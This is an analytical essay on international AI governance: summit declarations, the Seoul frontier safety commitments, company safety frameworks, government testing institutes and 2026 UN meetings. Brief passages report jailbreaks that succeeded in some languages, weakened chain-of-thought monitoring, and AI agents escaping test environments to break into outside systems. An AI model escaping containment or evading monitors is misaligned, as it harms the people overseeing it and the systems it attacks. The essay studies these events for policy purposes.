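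A British government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation almost word for word in reply to a question from the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

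The US and British governments gave opposite reasons for refusing to sign. The Americans disliked governance, and the British wanted the text to be clearer about it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to tell what the British government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility on AI safety. UKAI, a trade body, was cautiously pleased, partly because it hoped Britain could keep working closely with the US.

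The British complaint described the Paris statement fairly, but a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less on governance. The Paris statement uses the word "governance" five times, and the New Delhi text never uses it. The New Delhi text also supports secure AI only in general terms and does not mention national security. If those gaps justified a refusal in 2025, they should have justified another in 2026. One obvious difference is that the US signed the second time. That fits the suspicion that Downing Street denied, although British ministers may also have wanted to avoid snubbing India or refusing twice in a row.

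### The United States and China in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The US was on the list of endorsers the next day.

The two positions are compatible because the declaration establishes no global governance. It recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and promises to respect national sovereignty, both of which suit the American position. The US also had reasons to please India, the summit's host. On the Friday, the two countries signed a declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Dawn. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit.

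Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told reporters that wide endorsement, especially by a country that had refused to sign in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was milder, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". Kak's explanation fits the American change of position better than the idea that the Trump administration had become more open to international rules.

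China endorsed the declaration, though Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described the country as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

The Chinese government did attend, however. NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy* reports that India had formally invited China, and that India's consul general in Shanghai described China's acceptance as a sign of improving relations. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the main session on 19 February. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University had already served on one of the summit's working groups, joined several rounds of preparatory talks and made recommendations on the final documents, according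 to his institute, I-AIIG (2026). China had therefore taken part in the preparations, and low attendance at the summit made little difference to the text, which officials had finished beforehand.

Chen presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative in his speech. Kratsios rejected global governance the following day. Both governments could endorse the declaration because it left the subject out.

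### Companies, researchers and poorer countries

Matt Clifford, one of the organisers of the Bletchley summit, planned for about 100 people, split roughly evenly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. He kept the number small because of the size of the venue and to allow a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 representatives came. The official guest list has 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations.

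The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the guests would be people who had "already done thinking in this area". This is a reasonable way to get a useful two-day discussion, but it favours places that already have AI laboratories and policy institutes. About 40 of the 46 academic and civil society guests came from Europe or North America. The exceptions included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Wu's delegation called at the summit for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

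African representation improved at the later summits. Three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the same three endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven endorsed the Paris statement and 12 the New Delhi Declaration. But Nigeria, which had endorsed at all three earlier summits, was missing from the New Delhi list in late February, as was South Africa, which had signed in Paris.

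India's summit was the most open, drawing hundreds of thousands of people and admitting the public for the first couple of days. Perrigo reported long queues, road closures for official motorcades, and delegates who could not reach their own panels. After the organisers restricted entry at short notice, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty.

Participants disagreed about whether the summit's openness extended beyond who attended. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the summit's emphasis on welfare and happiness and doubted that a Western host would have chosen it. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of job losses and the effect on artists. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety and other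 risks in the corridors, but that the official outcome omitted them.

### Does wider participation weaken the text?

The summit texts that describe catastrophic or severe risks had the support of 28 and 27 countries, while those supported by 58 and 89 countries do not mention such risks. This may not mean that wider support leads to weaker texts, because there were only four summits, and the host, the theme and several of the governments in power changed along with the number of countries.

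Comparing two texts from the same summit removes most of those differences. At Bletchley, the ten countries that met on the second day agreed on testing, which the 28 had not done, and this supports the idea of a trade-off. Seoul produced the opposite result. Ten leaders endorsed a declaration that does not mention catastrophe, and a day later ministers from 27 countries agreed on the most specific language on extreme risk in the summit series. Technology ministers may be more willing than leaders to discuss details.

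The order of events is also a problem for the theory. The Paris text already had no language on catastrophe by 30 January 2025, 12 days before the refusals. The New Delhi wording was almost final on 10 February 2026. On 20 February India's technology minister still expected only "at least 70" signatories, and the total reached 88 the next day and 91 by 24 February. Those late signatures cannot have weakened a text that was already fixed. Countries more likely signed because the text was weak, which is close to Kak's argument. The number of countries could still have weakened the text earlier, if the hosts wrote cautiously to attract many signatories or if the many countries consulted asked for cuts.

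One explanation is that the host writes the first draft, and both France and India wanted investment and a broad agenda. A rival explanation is the change of government in Washington. This explains the American refusal to sign in Paris well but the Paris text less well, because French officials had told CSIS around the time of the Seoul summit, months before Donald Trump won the election, that safety would be only one of five topics.

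The third factor is the theme. The Seoul hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda but used the same invitation list as Bletchley, and the membership widened only later. CSIS saw "some merit" in the criticism that the extra topics had diluted what made the first summit distinctive. The host chooses the theme, so the two factors are hard to separate, but together they explain the texts better than the number of signatories does.

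Four summits cannot show whether 90 countries would accept strong language on extreme risk, because no host has offered it to them.

It is also unclear how much a long list of signatories helps with this problem. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the US, with a little in China, that other countries have no leverage to force a global conversation. If he is right, a host who drops a passage on loss of control to gain 30 more signatures loses more than it gains. Other countries still have a strong claim to be included, since a catastrophe would affect them too. But that is a reason to ask them what the text should say about the danger, and the hosts in Paris and New Delhi did not include that question in their declarations.

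## What companies and testing institutes promised, and what they did

AI companies made their promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the first day of the Seoul summit. None of the four summit declarations places a duty on a company, and the Commitments are the only text from the summit series under which a developer might have to stop building a model.

### The Seoul commitments, step by step

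The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. According to its page, the UK government added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The 20 signatories include the leading American developers and three Chinese ones, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

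Each company promised a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company chose its thresholds for intolerable risk and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. The full text of the commitment, as reproduced by AGORA, adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that promises only to avoid "unacceptable" risk has therefore not met its commitment.

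The company then tests its models against the thresholds before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or improving security around its weights, the numbers produced by training that would let a thief run the model. Next it estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and it may continue only if it judges that risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk that far, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

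The company makes all these judgements itself. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and it may keep commercially sensitive details from the public. It may change its approach as long as it announces the change and gives its reasons.

### From threshold to action at OpenAI

In August 2026, a model came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's version of the document promised at Seoul. Under the edition adopted in April 2025, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development because it could do serious harm even if never released. That edition required OpenAI to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

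According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction.

The framework also sets out who decides, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which assesses the model's capabilities. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group, but the board can reverse their decision.

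On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was adding safeguards by securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

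On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and had built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless prepared to release the model with stronger safeguards, as both its own framework and the Seoul text allow.

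OpenAI controlled so much of the process that I wouldn't call this good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does.

OpenAI slowed down on suspicion alone and added monitoring. But it also chose the threshold, ran the tests, designed the remedy and decided that the remedy was enough, and it was rewriting the framework during the same weeks. According to InfoQ, the finished model's documentation records a substantial decline in the effectiveness of chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI had just expanded as a safeguard.

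Outsiders could not tell who was doing the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. The table combines METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which identifies the three companies that already had detailed policies when they signed.

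| What the company has published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework that predates the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A framework written after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document that does not cover severe risks in the way promised | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

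Some companies published something on time but did not keep the promise. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, ran a public tracker of the commitments. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met them (press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)).

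Two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. European regulators may therefore receive the framework that Mistral promised the public at Seoul.

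### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% to 100%, with 0% meaning that the framework did not mention the subject. Wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher first assessed most of the criteria and another assessed those on governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency.

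Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores do not measure the share of promises that companies kept, because the Seoul text does not require many of the practices on the list. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational. An imaginary company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could have written a much stronger framework by borrowing from their competitors.

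Some of the weakest results concern promises the companies made at Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" without defining them. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do rather than measures it would take.

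The Future of Life Institute instead had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. No company earned better than a C+ overall. The two studies' results on frameworks alone are similar for the five companies that have a framework and appear in both.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute |
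|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Neither group is neutral. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third in SaferAI's study with 24%. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can identify exactly which judgments it disputes.

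Both studies depend largely on what companies write down, which is a harder problem. A careful company scores badly if its document is short, and good legal drafting could earn a careless company a high score. The Future of Life Institute's index bases its finding that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework on Anthropic's own survey response.

xAI is one of the few cases in which outsiders could compare words with actions. The company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had promised to share such results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them.

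### Frameworks that became weaker

xAI's final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places. In February 2025 the company had undertaken to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, and by August it said only that "we may notify" them. Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds less precise. An earlier version referred to AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. In the next version the comparison was with "historical rates", which is much harder to test.

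The most important change is that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. If a rival had already released a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, Meta could release an equally dangerous one without crossing its own threshold.

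Companies have a serious argument for such clauses. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the dangerous model still gets built and the careful developer loses its influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage when competitors use weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise of a unilateral pause and published a long explanation. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which the companies did not clearly justify.

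Anthropic complied with the Seoul text better than the other two, since it gave reasons for the change. But the text makes no exception for competition, so the promise to stop applies regardless of what others do. The argument about rivals is also weaker than it would be for a promise made alone, because the main American competitors all made this one together. It is stronger when the rivals are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed.

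Mistral objected to the Future of Life Institute's overall approach. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because businesses using such models can add the safety controls that suit them. It also said it was risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. This is a reasonable point about who should control safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework, since Meta had also released its models' weights and did publish one.

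### New Delhi and the White House

In New Delhi in February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a set of company promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Indian developers such as Sarvam joined alongside global companies. The companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments study jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. The commitments set no thresholds and did not revive the overdue frameworks promised in Seoul.

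In the United States, the nearest counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks made no provision for internal audit. Their effect will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish. The accord is also national, so it does not cover the Chinese and European signatories that never produced a framework.

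### The institutes that test models

At the Bletchley summit, companies agreed that governments would test new models before release, according to the UK Government's summary of the meeting. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this work, and the United States announced its own institute during the summit.

In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to early testing had not yet given the British institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

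The institutes' access to models later improved. The American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The American testers got around Claude's safeguards in most attempts. Such tests give governments information they can't get from a company's framework, but neither institute had the power to block a release.

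Testing before release can also come too late, because a model that can break into computer systems is already dangerous while thousands of employees are using it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

### The network and its joint tests

At Seoul, the ten leaders and the EU backed cooperation between their institutes. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not among them. By mid-2025 members had run three joint testing exercises.

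| Exercise | What members tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | A pilot for larger exercises |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Safeguards varied between languages and types of harm |
| July 2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Lessons mainly about how to test agents |

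The language exercise was the most informative. The testers asked models for help with violent and non-violent crime and with breaches of privacy and copyright, and also tried "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A request that a model refused in one language could succeed in another. Grading the answers with a second AI model, which is much cheaper than paying people, was also less reliable in some languages than in others. A company that tests only in English could therefore overestimate both its safeguards and its ability to measure them.

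These exercises taught the institutes how to test, and in the third the organisers said they were more interested in problems of method than in how the models performed. None of the three measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, the two dangers ministers had described at Seoul. Individual institutes do study these questions, but countries may be reluctant to share dangerous details with nine partners.

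### New names and a narrower purpose

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing for cyber and weapons risks and also began assessing foreign models. In December 2025 the institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

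With these changes, the British institute dropped the social harms on its list but kept the catastrophic ones and continued to study loss of control, which suggests that it was not retreating from extreme risk. The American change was larger, because the center now also has the job of helping industry, but the government kept the technical staff and the voluntary testing agreements. Meanwhile, more countries have set up their own institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

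### What would have happened without the summits

The clearest effect of the Seoul commitments is the nine frameworks that companies wrote after signing. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, since customers and regulators were beginning to ask for one, but the summit probably explains why they published so close together.

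These later documents also contain some ideas that the leading developers lacked. G42 promised annual external audits, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. On 24 of the 65 criteria used by Stelling and colleagues, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. One possible explanation, the researchers say, is that a company far from the frontier can promise a great deal because it does not expect to have to act on it.

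The Seoul summit deserves less credit for the Astra pause than Bletchley does, because OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI described its planned framework in a paper written for the summit (AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*). But OpenAI may have been working on the framework anyway. Anthropic had published its own policy several weeks before the summit.

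The promises had no visible effect on whether Chinese companies published safety frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one, and neither has DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Chinese companies were leaving the matter to their government.

The frameworks now have some legal force in California and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. In the EU, companies can use a framework to show compliance with the AI Act. By the time legislators acted, 12 companies had already met the requirement, which made it much harder for the industry to call it impractical. Legislators could have borrowed the idea from the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul, but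 the industry could then have made that objection more easily. Because precise promises are easier to break, the new laws also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

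## Declarations at the UN and by smaller groups of states

Governments that want something other than a summit declaration can either take the subject to the United Nations, where every state has a seat, or write a stronger text with the few governments that already agree. They tried both in the second half of 2026. American and Chinese officials attended the two UN meetings, but neither meeting was meant to produce a commitment. The smaller groups wrote commitments, but neither the US nor China signed them.

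### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

One argument for using the UN is that many countries are left out of other efforts to govern AI. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, well over half the UN's membership, belonged to none of the major international efforts, while seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one.

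The General Assembly responded by creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with the UN scientific panel. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups can all take part in the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, its job under resolution 79/325 is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to keep the discussion open and inclusive. Its mandate does not include making rules.

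The first session, co-chaired by diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries in access to AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a child safety pledge, controls on autonomous weapons, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030.

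In preparation, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with things like computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first. A declaration negotiated by 193 governments with those priorities would probably look more like the New Delhi text than the Seoul ministers' statement.

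The EU's delegate spoke about children, power grids, energy use and unpaid artists, but not about loss of control, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Eleven weeks later the president of the European Commission signed a much blunter text alongside 20 countries. The difference may be partly because more incidents involving AI agents became public over the summer. The EU also set a low standard for the Dialogue's success, proposing to judge it by "the clarity brought to the opportunities and challenges ahead" and by whether participants were willing to keep working together.

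At a closed discussion in late July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, several participants thought the session had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it abstract. Participants also noted that the scientific panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, so the panel could outlast the forum that is supposed to discuss its findings.

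Under the "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea from Geneva, the UN would connect existing initiatives and help them work together, without becoming a regulator. Smaller coalitions could then move ahead on shared priorities without needing all 193 governments to agree, which would prevent gridlock, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that speakers at the final plenary made a similar case, citing the UN's legitimacy and its ability to link its own work with that of the G7 and G20. This role is realistic, but it assumes that governments will make the difficult agreements elsewhere.

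Technical standards are another way around the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that Bilel Jamoussi, an official at the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, argued that week that they were the most practical place to start. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025 and is turning it into a testing system. Such a standard can get two laboratories to measure a model in the same way, but somebody still has to decide which result should stop a release.

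### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council has more power over UN member states than any other UN body. Its 15 members can impose obligations on every state, which no AI summit can do, but the US, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto a resolution.

Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the US held the second in December 2024, and South Korea planned another for September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting after a summer in which AI agents had escaped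 from test environments and broken into outside systems. France argued that the subject was the Council's business because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including for people who want to do harm.

In the UN General Assembly that week, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from 5 four years earlier.

Four guests briefed the Council, and the table summarizes their requests. Bengio's requests come from *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, and those of the three company heads come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

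| Speaker | Before a company builds or releases a model | When something goes wrong | Between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Proof of safety to independent experts, a licence and liability insurance | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one | Agreements to guarantee systems that are safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Strong evidence that people can align the system, monitor it and keep it safe | Fast, accurate reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
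| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify commitments |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Less development behind closed doors | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an AI agent did | Stronger standards for disclosure, and more open-source tools |

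All four wanted better incident reporting. This is the easiest item to agree on because governments can exchange reports without first settling how dangerous AI is or what to prohibit. They would still need to agree on what counts as an incident, which is why Bengio asked for a common definition.

Bengio went furthest. He wanted governments to agree that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and developers to show that a model was safe to train as well as safe to release. He compared this with the licensing of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Applied strictly, the rule would affect existing models. OpenAI's Astra, which had just met the company's "Critical" threshold, probably could not have received a licence to train under it.

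The company heads had told governments that competition prevented them from slowing down. Bengio rejected this, telling the Council that the race resulted from the companies' own choices: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also answered the suspicion that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, saying that independent experts had validated the behaviour they described. His position was somewhat awkward because he and his co-chair on the UN scientific panel had declined in July to recommend policies.

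Altman's request sounds close to Bengio's, but in Xinhua's account he did not specify who would judge the evidence. If the company would judge it, his proposal resembles the Seoul commitments. However, he told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

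Amodei's plan was the most diplomatic because it began with something every country might accept. States already promised in a 1972 treaty not to develop biological weapons by any means, so a ban on using AI to develop them would add little to their existing obligations to each other. The ban would be valuable because it would oblige states to control what companies and private users do with models. The treaty has no inspection system, a weakness that Amodei's verification proposal would have to avoid for AI.

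Unlike the others, Delangue, whose company was hit by one of the summer's attacks, thought the main danger was the uneven distribution of powerful AI, more than powerful AI itself. He was concerned about gaps between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and letting fear drive decisions. His remedy, spreading open-source tools more widely, helps defenders and makes power less concentrated. It would also make some of Bengio's remedy harder to apply, since regulators cannot take back a model that anyone has been able to download.

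Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He told the Council that even dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to use international meetings to share good practice, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports. He had already warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control" in New Delhi seven months earlier, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

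Kratsios had a point about speed, since companies now release new frontier models every few months, and a global regulator that needed the consent of rival powers might take years to write a rule. But even with good practice, his alternative leaves a gap, because an American institution that can test American models has no way to make a Chinese developer test anything.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position on the UN, saying it should be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that humans must keep the final decision over military uses. But much of his speech was about access. He defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, promoted open-source models and criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides. ABC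 News reports that he also accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He repeated the argument at another Council debate on 24 November, objecting to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was probably referring to American restrictions on chips.

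The two governments disagreed over the UN, but in these accounts neither offered to accept outside limits on its own developers. Fu wanted a global framework based on broad consensus, which would have to include China, and Kratsios did not want one at all. Russia's position was close to the American one on substance. Its delegate said states should set controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

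Two of the five permanent members were more receptive. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for global rules written within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

The Security Council met for a briefing, where members make statements but do not vote. A binding resolution on frontier AI would need the United States, China and Russia at least not to veto it, and on this evidence the United States would veto any resolution that created a new institution. The meeting produced no rule, but with every permanent member present, it did put loss of control on the record as a matter of international security, which the summits in Paris and New Delhi did not do.

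### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Norway, Finland and 18 other countries, with Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The call is less than a page long, and the version posted by the President of Finland contains three demands, each addressed to a different group.

The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to do the work. Only a legislature can make such testing mandatory, and although the people who signed the Call lead governments, none of them promised in it to pass such a law.

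They made milder demands of governments, asking them to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

In their third and boldest demand, the leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Several bodies already write standards, and calling a meeting is easy. Verification would be harder, because the institution would have to check what happens inside data centres that belong mostly to American and Chinese companies, and both governments would have to let it in. The meetings would depend on verification too, because without it the institution might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only when the developer chose to say so.

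The Call is the first text in which a group of national leaders tied capability thresholds to a response by states. The Seoul ministers had planned to develop proposals on thresholds but then stopped pursuing the subject. The Call also addresses risk and development together, which the hosts in Paris and New Delhi did not try to do. Its signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore, so a government that wants access to AI can also support strong language on control.

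The original list omits the US, China and the four countries that have led the summits: the UK, South Korea, France and India. It also omits Switzerland, the next host, but includes the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host after Geneva. The Call remained open for other leaders to sign.

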